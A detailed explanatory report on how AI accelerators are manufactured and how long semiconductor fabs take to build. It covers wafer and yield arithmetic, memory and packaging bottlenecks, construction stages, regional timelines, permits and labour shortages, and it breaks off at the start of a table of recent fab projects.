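# Semiconductor fab construction times and the limits on scaling AI hardware production

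## How an AI accelerator is made and how output is measured

An AI accelerator is a chip package built to train or run AI models. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. Factories called fabs make the chips on wafers, which are silicon discs that each hold many chips and measure 300 mm across in advanced fabs. Only a handful of firms run fabs that can make these chips. Dylan Patel says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that a fab takes two to three years to build, while a data centre takes less than one. How quickly the world can add AI computing power therefore depends on how fast firms can build fabs and how much existing fabs can produce.

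### From blank wafer to finished package

Nvidia designs its accelerators but owns no fabs. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes the logic chips, which do the calculating. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with a name such as N5, N3 or N2. The number is only a label, and a smaller one means a newer node. "Leading edge" refers to the newest nodes in volume production. In 2026 that includes N2, which TSMC is bringing up at several fabs at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. Most new accelerators use N3, including Nvidia's current generation, Rubin. The previous generation, Blackwell, uses a version of N5.

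Rubin is a good example to follow through the process. One package holds two large logic chips, some smaller chips that handle connections, and eight stacks of memory (Chu, Patel and Nishball, *Vera Rubin*, 2026). Each large chip is about as big as a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, roughly 26 by 33 mm.

A blank wafer goes through thousands of steps in the fab, most of which add a thin film of material or remove part of one. Lithography determines where the material stays. A machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes under light, and a scanner then shines light onto it through a mask, which acts as a stencil. Patel counts about 70 masks for one N3 wafer. About 20 of them need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes, and the rest use older deep ultraviolet machines. Between steps, the wafers travel in sealed pods along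 overhead tracks. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC gives an ultra rare video look inside its fabs* describes footage of hundreds of these pods moving through TSMC's Arizona fab. Finally, workers test the wafer and cut it into individual chips, or dies.

Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory in their own fabs. They print DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on wafers, then stack the dies and connect them vertically. The resulting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can feed data to a processor much faster than ordinary DRAM can.

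Packaging joins the logic dies to the memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), accelerators need CoWoS because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between processor and memory. TSMC does most of this work itself but has at times outsourced some to packaging specialists such as ASE and Amkor. The package then goes through final assembly and another round of tests before a server maker installs it in a rack.

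### Time in process

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that fabs make an accelerator's logic dies roughly 16 weeks before it ships and that CoWoS packaging takes place roughly 8 weeks before it ships. The HBM has to be on hand when packaging begins. An accelerator that ships in mid-December would contain logic dies made in late August and would have gone into packaging around 20 October.

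The logic figure depends on where the count starts. In the methodology for its chip components dataset, Epoch AI uses 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, because there it counts from the completed wafer. Testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more. These are typical durations from industry sources, and any single product may take more or less time. Even a fab with idle machines would need about four months to turn an extra order into extra accelerators.

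### Wafer starts, yield and the smallest input

Fab capacity is usually measured in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers a fab begins to process each month. TSMC sorts its fabs into sizes of about 10,000, about 25,000 and more than 100,000 wafers a month. Capacity at one node cannot freely substitute for capacity at another. TSMC reports a total capacity of more than 16 million wafers a year, counting smaller wafers by their 300 mm equivalent, but Epoch AI's estimates for the N3 and N5 families in 2025 add up to only about 3.4 million.

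Yield is the share of chips that work. It links wafers to chips:

Chips per month = wafer starts per month × chips per wafer × yield

A 300 mm wafer fits about 60 whole logic dies of Rubin's size, roughly 26 by 33 mm. Epoch AI puts yields at advanced nodes between 50% and 85%, with larger dies toward the bottom of that range because they are more likely to contain a defect. At a 60% yield, a fab with 25,000 wafer starts a month would produce 25,000 × 60 × 0.6 = 900,000 good dies a month, enough for 450,000 packages with two dies each. Raising the yield to 70% would add 75,000 packages a month without any new machines. Designers also build in spares to protect yield. For example, Nvidia prints 91 cores on the Vera CPU that accompanies Rubin but uses only 88.

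Packaging has a yield as well, and failures there are expensive, because a bad package takes its good logic dies and memory stacks with it. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of packages survive in the mature version of CoWoS and somewhat fewer in the newer version that Nvidia adopted for Blackwell. To find how many logic wafers a given number of accelerators requires, it therefore divides by both yields:

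Logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Good logic dies are of no use without memory and a package to put them in, so a second rule caps the total:

Accelerator output = the smallest of what logic, memory and packaging each allow

Rubin output is the smallest of three numbers: good logic dies divided by two, HBM stacks divided by eight, and the number of packages the CoWoS lines can complete. If TSMC could make logic and packages for 72,000 Rubins in a month but the memory firms delivered only 400,000 HBM stacks, Nvidia would get 50,000 accelerators, and extra logic dies would not raise that number without more memory.

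The input that most limits production has changed over time. Epoch AI finds that packaging limited output in late 2024 and early 2025, and that HBM did later in 2025, when AI firms were taking nearly all of it. By March 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) counted N3 wafers among the biggest constraints, followed closely by memory.

Shipments in one quarter can be higher or lower than what the fabs made in that quarter, because firms can stockpile the input they have too much of and use it later. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held $8.8 billion of unfinished products, including logic dies still waiting for memory and packaging. Over a year or two, the input in shortest supply limits output, and firms plan around it. Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC sets its packaging capacity with the supply of N3 wafers in mind, since it would gain nothing from packaging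 lines without chips to package.

### Chips, computing power and gigawatts

Companies and analysts measure AI hardware output by number of chips, total computing power or gigawatts. These measures can grow at very different rates.

A chip count can differ depending on whether it counts dies or packages. Nvidia first called its Rubin rack NVL144, after the 144 large logic dies inside. In late December 2025 it returned to the name NVL72, after the 72 packages, though the hardware had not changed.

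Total computing power is the number of accelerators multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, which depends on the precision of the arithmetic. With four-bit numbers (FP4), Nvidia's Rubin chip performs 35 quadrillion operations per second, 3.5 times as many as the GB200 version of Blackwell. With 16-bit numbers, it performs only about 1.6 times as many. Nvidia also advertises 50 quadrillion for Rubin, but the chip approaches that rate only when the data contain many zeros it can skip. Chu and colleagues think the higher figure may turn out to be marketing.

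Data centre developers prefer to measure capacity in gigawatts of electrical power because power connections limit what they can install. A gigawatt of AI chips means enough accelerators and servers to draw one gigawatt, excluding cooling and power losses. A Blackwell chip draws 1,000 to 1,400 watts and a Rubin up to 2,300, although Nvidia also offers a more efficient 1,800-watt setting and operators can choose a limit in software. The same accelerators can therefore count as more or fewer gigawatts depending on how their owner runs them.

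A claim that AI hardware production has doubled means little without a unit. If Nvidia sold one million Blackwell packages in one year and one million Rubin packages in the next, the number of chips would stay the same. Their total computing power at FP4 would be 3.5 times as high, and the maximum power draw of the chips alone would rise from 1.4 gigawatts to 2.3.

### The wafer bill for one gigawatt

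Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in March 2026 what one gigawatt of Rubin systems takes to make:

| Type of wafer | Wafers per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| N3 logic | about 55,000 |
| N5 logic | about 6,000 |
| DRAM | about 170,000 |

Patel adds that this work would occupy about three and a half EUV machines. These numbers are an analyst's estimate, made months before Rubin shipped in volume. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC was producing 400,000 N3 wafers a quarter at the end of 2025, so 55,000 wafers is a little under two weeks of output at that rate.

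The wafer count covers whole systems. A Rubin rack contains 72 accelerators, 36 Vera CPUs and 36 switch chips, and Chiam and colleagues report that the CPUs and switches also use N3. The rack also has about 21 terabytes of HBM and up to 55 terabytes of ordinary DRAM attached to the CPUs, which is probably why memory needs almost three times as many wafers as logic.

Figures from Chiam and colleagues allow a rough check. They calculate that a quarter of the 437,000 N3 wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 could instead yield about 0.7 million Rubins. That is 6.4 accelerators per wafer, so 55,000 wafers would make about 350,000. A gigawatt divided among that many accelerators gives each about 2.9 kilowatts, which is consistent with a chip that draws around 2 kilowatts plus its share of the rest of the rack. The agreement suggests the arithmetic is right but adds little independent support,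 since both estimates come from SemiAnalysis. Die size alone does not explain the figure of 6.4, because 60 dies per wafer at a 60% yield would be enough for 18 Rubins. The other N3 chips in the rack explain part of the difference, and lower yields would have to explain much of the rest.

Young Liu, the chairman of the server maker Foxconn, expects fewer chips per gigawatt than SemiAnalysis does. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports his estimate that a one-gigawatt Rubin data centre will hold up to 3,557 racks, or about 256,000 accelerators at 3.9 kilowatts each. His gigawatt probably has to supply the whole site, including cooling. On that definition, and at the same 6.4 accelerators per wafer, a gigawatt requires about 40,000 N3 wafers instead of 55,000. Forecasts in gigawatts are therefore comparable only if they define the gigawatt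 the same way.

The same conversion applies to actual shipments. Nvidia said on 1 December 2026 that it was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month. That is 72,000 accelerators and 576,000 HBM stacks, according to the Korean news report *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). At 350,000 accelerators per gigawatt, this is about 0.2 gigawatts a month, or 2.5 gigawatts a year at a constant pace. It requires roughly 11,000 N3 wafers and 35,000 DRAM wafers a month.

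### How output can grow

Output can grow through better chips, a shift of existing capacity, or new capacity. Better designs and higher yields get more computing power from the same wafers. Shifting capacity gives AI firms wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones and PCs, as in the smartphone calculation by Chiam and colleagues, who point out that the additional accelerators would still need memory and packaging. Adding capacity requires more machines and, once the existing buildings are full, more buildings. This is the slowest of the three, even in the simpler parts of the supply chain. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that the substrate, packaging and testing capacity Nvidia agreed to finance in October 2026 will arrive from 2027 through 2028.

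## How a fab is built, step by step

Like Patel, TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei says a new fab takes two to three years to build. Nenni (2026), in *TSMC to Elon Musk*, quotes him adding one to two years for the ramp, the period in which a fab goes from its first wafers to full output at good yield. Construction time runs from the start of building work to the start of production. Total lead time runs from the decision to build to the end of the ramp, so it also includes permits and design. Wei's figures add up to a total of three to five years, or more if they leave out permits and design.

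The table shows a typical duration for each stage. The ramp figure is Wei's. The others are rough and come from a vendor's blog post, Supplyics' *2026 Semiconductor Fab Construction Timeline and Global Capacity Utilization Analysis*.

| Stage | Typical duration | What has to be ready first |
|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | 6–12 months | a site with access to power and water |
| Foundations, shell and water plant | 12–18 months | permits |
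| Cleanroom | 9–12 months | an enclosed building |
| Tool installation and qualification | 12–15 months | clean air, power, water and gases |
| Ramp to full output | 12–24 months | a process that passes its tests |

One after another, the four stages before the ramp would take 39 to 57 months. Builders usually need less because they overlap them.

### Site, permits and design

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021) explains that the site for a greenfield fab, meaning one built on new land, can cover hundreds of acres and should be away from earthquake zones, highways, airports and railways, whose vibrations disturb the tools. Samsung's site in Austin, Texas, covers a square mile. A modern fab uses around five million gallons (19 million litres) of water a day, and a leading-edge fab can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. The electricity supply also has to be steady. When the Texas grid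 failed in February 2021, several chip factories shut down for weeks, and Samsung alone lost over $270 million.

Site preparation has no typical duration. An established science park may already have power lines and water mains, while on undeveloped land the utility may have to build a substation first. Permitting also varies with local rules. Besides the usual environmental approvals, the owner needs permits for particular chemicals and gases, and VerWey warns that these permits can delay or even halt operations.

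Design work can continue while the authorities review the application. Engineers need to know early which tools the fab will hold, because the tools determine how much power, gas and cooling each part of the building requires. Samsung asked its equipment suppliers to begin safety-compliance work for its second fab in Taylor, Texas, months before construction was due to start, according to *Samsung steps up Taylor Fab 2 preparations as foundry capacity tightens* (Wang, 2026). Some builders also create a digital model of the whole plant at this stage and test it for problems. Exyte, a German engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs, calls this "virtual commissioning" in *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*.

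### Foundations and shell

Once the permits arrive, excavation can start. For a single fab, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, builders remove more than a million cubic metres of soil and rock, then pour 600,000 cubic metres of concrete. The finished building has four levels, and chip production takes place on only one of them:

- The top level holds the fans and other systems that supply clean air.
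- Below it is the cleanroom, the filtered, vibration-controlled hall in which the production tools stand.
- The next level down, the sub-fab, contains pumps, transformers and power cabinets, along with the pipes that run to and from the tools.
- The lowest level has the chillers, the compressors and the large mains that feed those pipes.

Much of a fab's structure is designed to limit vibration. A chip has dozens of patterned layers, and each must line up with the one beneath it to within a few nanometres. Vibration too faint for a person to feel can spoil an exposure. Builders put the cleanroom on a waffle slab, a thick concrete floor stiffened by a grid of ribs, with openings that let air and pipes through to the sub-fab.

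Some firms now build upwards to save land. SK Hynix is building its first fab at Yongin, South Korea, with three production floors stacked on top of each other, according to *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027* (Han, 2026). Each floor has to be nearly as steady as one close to the ground.

### Air, water and gases

Cleanroom work can begin in any part of the building that has a roof and walls. According to Supplyics, the air must meet ISO Class 1 to Class 4. Class 1 permits at most ten particles of 0.1 micrometres or larger in a cubic metre of air, and Class 4 permits 10,000. A particle that size is wider than the finest features of an advanced chip, so even one can ruin a die. Fans push air down through filters in the ceiling and out through the floor, then recirculate it at a constant temperature and humidity. Construction is a major source of dust, so crews have to finish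 the drilling and concrete work in an area before they can seal it, clean it and balance the airflow.

Fabs rinse wafers with ultrapure water, which has to be almost free of minerals, particles and bacteria. Exyte's *Delivering complex fabs with speed and precision* describes a fab in Dresden where the builders needed this water to test the tools. They knew from experience that an ultrapure water system can take up to eight weeks to reach specification, so they worked backwards from the deadline and installed a temporary system early.

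The pipes, ducts and cables take up a large part of the budget. Quartz, citing the website Construction Physics, reports that air handling, exhaust and ultrapure water account for nearly two-thirds of the facility's cost, compared with less than 20% for building services in a family home. Joycelyn Yue of the construction company Skanska, writing for the chip industry association SEMI, puts mechanical, electrical and plumbing work at only about 25% of total construction cost. The two figures are probably shares of different totals, and Yue's total may include the tools.

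Builders can save time by assembling pipework off site. For the Dresden fab, an Exyte company in the Czech Republic built modules of about seven by three metres, complete with pipes, while work on the site continued. Cranes lowered finished sections of vertical pipework, 18 to 20 metres tall, through the open roof. The main pipes of the 15,000-square-metre sub-fab all came from off-site workshops. Exyte says the share made off site may reach 60% or 70% on other projects.

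### Tools

A tool is one machine that processes or measures wafers. A large fab has about 2,000 tools in a cleanroom of about 40,000 square metres, or about 20 square metres per tool including the space around it, according to figures that Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz presented at a 2025 industry conference and Semiconductor Digest reported. Each tool has an average of 50 connections, so workers have to make and test about 100,000 in total. (Semiconductor Digest prints "over 50,000", but 2,000 times 50 is 100,000.) Intel's typical fab is smaller, with 1,200 tools, but still contains 9 million metres of cable.

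Tool installation means bringing in each machine, positioning it and connecting it to power, cooling water, gases, chemicals, exhaust and data. One EUV machine travels in 40 freight containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Builders used to finish the building before moving any tools in. In Exyte's *Tool Install on increasingly complex semiconductor projects*, project manager Mark Mak says builders increasingly do both at once, with tools arriving just as crews are ready for them. This saves months but leaves less room for error. A tool that arrives early has to be stored on a crowded site, and a late one delays all the work that depends on it. EUV machines may arrive late because they are in short supply.

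Supplyics allows 12 to 15 months for tools and qualification, which looks reasonable and perhaps a little short compared with the timeline for TSMC's second Arizona fab. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on 16 April, Wei said that construction of the fab was already complete and that volume production would begin in the second half of 2027, a gap of at least 14 months.

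### Qualification and ramp

During qualification, technicians check that each machine meets its specification. Engineers then run test wafers through the complete process, measure the results and adjust the settings. This requires at least one working tool of every type, because each wafer has to pass through all of them. A full run takes weeks or months, and engineers may have to wait that long to see whether an early change has worked. A firm that already runs the same process in another fab can copy its settings, which makes qualification easier than it is for a new node.

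Customers can receive chips before the fab reaches full capacity. Crews keep installing tools after production starts, while engineers trace defects and raise the yield. To see how much output is lost during this ramp, suppose a fab designed for 25,000 wafer starts a month climbs evenly from zero to that rate over 18 months, while its yield rises from 40% to 60%. It would start 225,000 wafers in that time, half as many as a fab at full capacity. At 60 dies per wafer, it would make about 7.2 million good dies, compared with 16.2 million from a mature fab of the same size.

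The ramp also requires people who can run the fab, and they are scarce in the United States. *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge* (In Business Phoenix) reports a forecast that American chipmakers will need about 189,000 more engineers, technicians and computer scientists between 2026 and 2030, and that at least 127,000 of those jobs will lack a qualified candidate.

### What sets the critical path

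The critical path is the longest chain of tasks that must be done one after another, and a fab can open sooner only if that chain gets shorter. It usually runs from permits through building the shell, fitting out the cleanroom and installing the tools to qualification. Design, pipe assembly, tool manufacturing and staff training can happen in parallel, as long as each is finished before a step on the critical path depends on it.

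The midpoints of Supplyics's ranges give a sample schedule: 9 months for design and permits, 15 for the shell, 10.5 for the cleanroom, and 13.5 for tools and qualification. Done one after another, these stages take 48 months. If crews start on the cleanroom at one end of the building six months before they finish the shell at the other, and move in the first tools three months before the whole cleanroom is ready, the total falls to 39 months.

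In that schedule, the firm installs the first tools about 25 months after deciding to build. If a tool takes two years to arrive, the firm has to order it within about six weeks of that decision, before getting a permit. If the firm orders late, the tool can arrive after the building is ready and delay the fab.

McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* found that key mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems arrived late on too many projects, even when builders had ordered them well in advance and suppliers had confirmed the dates. On one fab, though, a central system for monitoring progress and risks helped cut eight weeks from the schedule.

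Experienced builders can build much faster than the sample schedule. Exyte puts the average in Taiwan at 19 months from permits and design to handover of the building. TrendForce reports that Western projects take longer mainly because permits are slow and construction can't continue around the clock. Night shifts mainly shorten the stages that depend on labour.

### Cost and labour

Exyte estimates that a large fab costs over $20 billion in total, including $4–6 billion for the facility. Most of the rest is spent on tools, which cost an average of roughly $7–8 million each. A delay to the building can therefore hold up equipment worth about three times as much as the building.

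Semiconductor Digest gives the labour needed for construction as 30–40 million work hours. Taking 35 million hours, two years of building and 2,000 hours per worker per year:

Average workforce = 35,000,000 ÷ (2 × 2,000) = 8,750 workers

The full range of hours implies 7,500 to 10,000 workers, which is consistent with other figures. Yue says a large project can have around 10,000 workers on site each day, and Intel's figure of 6,000 construction workers would supply 36 million hours in three years. Doing the same work in one year would take an average of 17,500 people, many of them in rooms where crews already get in each other's way.

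Twenty such projects at once would need 175,000 workers on average, and more at the peak. Twenty is a realistic number, since TSMC alone is building about that many. Taipei Times (2026) quotes Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, saying that the company is building 25 fabs and packaging plants in 2026, compared with five or six a year in the past. TrendForce reports nearly 20 from the same talk, and TSMC gave a figure of 18 in May, including five packaging plants, according to *TSMC Symposium* (Brown, 2026). TSMC's own projects probably need fewer than 175,000 workers, because packaging plants take less work than fabs and its Taiwanese crews are unusually efficient.

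Other chipmakers need builders as well. SEMI counts nearly 89 fabs in planning or construction for 2026 to 2030 (Han, 2026, *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035*). If each took 35 million hours to build, they would occupy more than 310,000 workers throughout those five years. Many are smaller than Exyte's example, so the real number is probably lower.

A shortage of skilled tradespeople can slow a project even when there are plenty of general labourers. In her article for SEMI, Yue calls skilled labour the industry's biggest constraint, ahead of capital and technology. A fab needs electricians, pipefitters and welders who know how to work without contaminating a cleanroom. An apprenticeship lasts several years, so a firm that starts training electricians when it breaks ground may not have them in time. If many projects start together, they reach the pipe and cable work at the same time and compete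 for the same workers.

The shortage is worst where few people have built a fab before. Fortune (2025) reports that Wei told President Trump it would be "very, very difficult" to finish TSMC's $100 billion Arizona expansion in five years because there were too few skilled workers. Exyte expects the United States to need roughly 60,000 fab construction workers through the end of the decade, enough for about seven of its large projects at a time. Workers' experience also matters. Blaschitz noted that Taiwanese construction drawings leave out half the detail in Western ones because the crews do this work every day and do not need it.

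### Empty shells and existing sites

Since tools make up most of the cost, a firm can afford to put up a building before it knows when it will need the capacity. If air, water and exhaust systems account for two-thirds of a $4–6 billion facility, the bare structure costs about $1.3–2 billion, or at most a tenth of the cost of the finished fab. VerWey puts the shell at 20% to 40% of total spending, but he seems to include all the supporting systems.

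Building an empty shell in advance takes design, permits and heavy construction off the critical path. Based on Supplyics' durations, this saves 18 to 30 months and leaves 21 to 27 months for the cleanroom, tools and qualification. If the firm also completes the cleanroom in advance, only 12 to 15 months remain, but the firm has spent the full $4–6 billion on a building that earns nothing. The firm also has to fix the layout and floor strength before it knows which tools it will buy. Blaschitz still advises fab owners to build ahead of demand, partly so that they can hire workers before other firms compete for them.

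Extending an existing site also saves time, because the land, roads and trained staff are already there, and the power and water connections may have spare capacity. VerWey notes that chipmakers often buy more land than they first need so they can expand later. TSMC is adding an N3 fab to its cluster in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2027. It also plans to wind down two old fabs that process smaller wafers and use the space to support leading-edge production.

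Existing sites also have drawbacks. The Dresden fab was an extension with no room to spread out, so its builders had to put most of the technical infrastructure underground. Mak adds that old sites often have narrow roads that crews cannot block and little space to store heavy equipment. New tools may also need custom software to work with the older systems.

### Why a data centre is faster to build

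Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, according to Patel. The largest sites take longer. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites that Epoch AI tracks, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction and treats a site as operational at the first sign of electrical load, when some halls may still be empty.

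A data centre is a much simpler building than a fab. Servers need power and cooling, but they tolerate dust and vibration that would stop a fab. They also arrive in racks that the manufacturer has already assembled and tested. A data centre can open one hall at a time and earn money from the first, but a fab can't sell anything until every type of tool in the sequence works.

Delays in getting electricity can cancel much of this advantage. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* reports that the wait for a grid connection has grown from 12–18 months in 2022 to four years or more, and that large transformers take two to four years to arrive. Developers avoid some of these delays by ordering early. Patel says Google is already paying deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Data centres also compete with fabs for electricians, so a rush to build data centres can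 slow construction of the fabs meant to supply their chips.

Suppose a company with power and permits already secured breaks ground on a data centre and a fab in January 2027. The data centre could be running during 2028. By Wei's figures, the fab would start production between early 2029 and early 2030 and reach full output between early 2030 and early 2032. The data centre's accelerators would have to come from fabs already running or under construction.

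## How long fabs have taken in practice

The historical average is slightly below Wei's two to three years. In his October 2021 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), VerWey examined about 635 greenfield fabs built worldwide between 1990 and 2020. On average, production started 682 days, or about 22 months, after construction began.

### The CSET data

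The dates come from World Fab Forecast, a commercial database that SEMI compiles. The regional averages for the full 30 years are:

| Region | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19.2 |
| South Korea | 620 | 20.4 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 21.5 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 22.7 |
| China | 701 | 23.0 |
| Americas | 736 | 24.2 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 25.7 |

Fabs in the slowest region took a third longer than fabs in the fastest. Fabs in the Americas, most of them in the United States, took about two months longer than the world average and five months longer than fabs in Japan.

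In the 1990s, a new fab in the United States took an average of 665 days to build, only 55 more than one in Taiwan. In the 2010s, the American average was 918 days, while Taiwan averaged 642 and China 675. Companies also built fewer fabs in the United States, 22 in the 2010s compared with 55 in the 1990s. In China, the number rose from 14 to 95.

VerWey reports only averages, so his figures cannot show whether most projects slowed down or a few slowed down a lot. The rise of 253 days per fab adds up to about 15 years of extra construction across all 22 fabs. Three projects that each stood idle for five years would account for that, even if the other 19 were built as fast as American fabs were in the 1990s.

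Size seems to make little difference. VerWey also looked at fabs with a capacity of at least 100,000 wafer starts per month:

| Region | Days for fabs above 100,000 wafer starts a month |
|---|---|
| China | 655 |
| South Korea | 664 |
| Japan | 666 |
| Southeast Asia | 720 |
| Taiwan | 731 |

China built 32 of these fabs, Taiwan and Southeast Asia built four each, and the United States built none. Foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own most of the advanced fabs in China, so the Chinese figure partly reflects the experience of Korean and Taiwanese firms. The threshold of 100,000 wafer starts may also be lower than it sounds. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, the industry typically converts capacity to 200 mm wafers, which have less than half the area of the 300 mm wafers that advanced fabs use. If the threshold follows that convention, it equals about 44,000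 starts on 300 mm wafers.

VerWey's figures leave out much of the total lead time. His count begins after the site search, design work and permits, and ends before the ramp to full output. The OECD, which also uses SEMI data, counts a fab as in production from "first silicon", the first wafers that go through the whole process as a test. If VerWey's production dates follow the same rule, they may fall months before the first sale. If the ramp takes one to two years, as Wei says, the average fab would need roughly three to four years from the start of construction to full output. VerWey's figures also exclude extensions of existing fabs, which Samsung and TSMC often undertake.

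The sample also includes only fabs that had reached production by December 2020, so it omits cancelled projects and slow ones that began in, say, 2018 and were still unfinished. The averages for the 2010s are therefore probably too low. The OECD adds that such databases rely partly on estimates and cover China unevenly.

### Why Exyte's figures differ

Exyte's figures suggest a much wider gap between the United States and Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives the company's breakdown, in months:

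| Region | Permits and design | Construction starts in month | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14–20 | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Europe | 10–18 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Taiwan | 6–13 | 6 | 13 | 19 |

Each total adds the construction time to the shortest time for permits and design. If construction had to wait for the longest time instead, the totals would be 44 months in the United States and 26 in Taiwan, and the gap would hardly change.

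The two sources start and stop counting at different points. The next table compares them, again in months:

| Measure | United States | Taiwan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte, including permits and design | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| Exyte, construction only | 24 | 13 | 11 |
| VerWey, 2010s | 30 | 21 | 9 |

Exyte's gap is 10 months wider than VerWey's, but eight of those months disappear when both counts begin at the start of construction. Over the full 30 years, VerWey's gap between the Americas and Taiwan is less than three months, because American fabs were built nearly as quickly as Taiwanese ones in the 1990s.

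The end points probably differ as well. Exyte's construction times are six months shorter than VerWey's in the United States and eight months shorter in Taiwan, which would make sense if Exyte stopped counting at the handover of the building and VerWey counted until the first wafers. Semiconductor Digest describes Exyte's end point as the time when wafer production can start, but handover is more likely because 13 months from groundbreaking would leave almost no time to install 2,000 tools.

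The two sources disagree about Southeast Asia. Exyte ranks Singapore and Malaysia just behind Taiwan in speed, while VerWey finds the region slower than any other. Exyte covers only those two countries in the region, and probably more recent projects. Singapore also offers chipmakers plots that already have power and roads, as well as finished buildings with chilled water and gas supplies. Ready plots mainly save time before construction starts, and VerWey does not count that time.

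### Do permits slow American fabs?

VerWey attributes part of the American delay to permits, and TrendForce's *Opening of TSMC Kumamoto Plant Nears, Yet Delay in Arizona Plant* (2024) repeats that explanation. VerWey's data do not support it for the permits that a firm needs before it breaks ground, because he starts counting the 918 days after the firm has obtained them.

Exyte's figures include the stage before construction, so they do show a delay from permits. American projects begin construction eight months later than Taiwanese ones, but Exyte combines permits with design, so permits explain at most eight months of the 19-month gap. The other 11 months arise during construction. European projects take 24 months to build, the same as American ones, even though they start four months sooner and follow different environmental laws.

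Some permits can cause delays after construction has begun. A fab needs approval for its emissions, and changing its equipment can require a new application. VerWey cites Intel's fab in Aloha, Oregon, where a flexible air permit let the company make 150 to 200 changes to its equipment and processes without a separate review of each, provided that total emissions stayed under an agreed limit. This saved Intel hundreds of business days. Such delays could have lengthened VerWey's construction times, but he has no data on how often they occurred. The Clean Air Act was also in force in the 1990s, when American fabs took 665 days to build.

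An environmental impact statement, a detailed study under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), took 4.5 years on average across 1,276 statements from 2010 to 2018. That average covers projects of all kinds and is weak evidence about the fabs in VerWey's sample. NEPA applies to major federal actions, such as a decision to fund a project. *Implementing CHIPS*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls NEPA review "new territory" for chipmakers, which were used to state and local permits. It adds that the federal Environmental Protection Agency issues less than 5% of the country's environmental permits.

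Air permits are a more plausible cause of delay before construction. VerWey cites a 2017 White House report which found that Clean Air Act permits could take 12 to 18 months for some large projects. That is close to the 14 to 20 months that Exyte allows for permits and design together, so an air permit alone could determine when a firm breaks ground.

### What permitting reform changed

The main change since VerWey's study began with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $52 billion for the American chip industry. Any fab that took the money became subject to NEPA review, and CSIS reports that firms feared delays of more than two years. Not every fab would have needed a full impact statement, because agencies first do a shorter environmental assessment and ask for the full statement only if they expect significant harm. But fabs did not qualify for the exemption that lets most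 small projects skip both steps.

A later law exempts certain fabs from federal environmental assessments. This largely returns those fabs to the rules they faced before 2022 and removes a delay that the subsidies would otherwise have introduced. Firms still need state, local and air permits. Tom's Hardware doubts that the exemption will bring American schedules close to Taiwan's, and Exyte's numbers support this doubt. If American projects could start building as early as Taiwanese ones, they would take 30 months in total instead of 38, still 11 months longer than in Taiwan.

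Governments can do more than speed up approvals. When Micron first planned a fab in Taiwan, the country's investment authority helped it acquire land, coordinated work on underground pipelines and organised job fairs. VerWey thinks such support shortens construction but says its value is hard to measure.

### Experience and working hours

Blaschitz names experience and suppliers as main reasons for Taiwan's speed. He gives the example of a very large American-owned fab that was built there in about 20 months. This suggests that American ownership doesn't itself make construction slow.

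VerWey's figures partly support this explanation. American construction slowed as the number of projects fell, and China's average construction time fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s as the number rose. But China took longer per fab in the 2000s, when it built 75, than in the 1990s, when it built 14. Taiwan built about the same number in every decade, yet its average rose from 610 days to 703 and then fell to 642. Practice probably helps, but other changes, such as larger and more complicated fabs, can outweigh it.

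Taiwan's round-the-clock shifts could explain a large part of the gap. Suppose its sites put in twice as many hours a week as American ones. That would reduce construction from 24 months to 13 only if labour set the pace for 22 of the 24 months:

24 − 22 ÷ 2 = 13

This is unlikely, because concrete needs time to cure and some equipment arrives late however many people are on site. Running a site for all 168 hours of the week instead of 40 could close the gap even if only 14 or 15 months of the work depended on labour. Few American projects could find enough workers for that, given the shortage of electricians and pipefitters. Nobody has published data that separate the effect of longer hours from that of more skilled crews, and the two tend to occur together.

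The owners of some American projects have also chosen to slow them down. This is clearer from the recent history of individual fabs than from the averages.

### Promised and actual dates

The table gives the position of the main recent projects in early December 2026.

| Fab | Change of schedule | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
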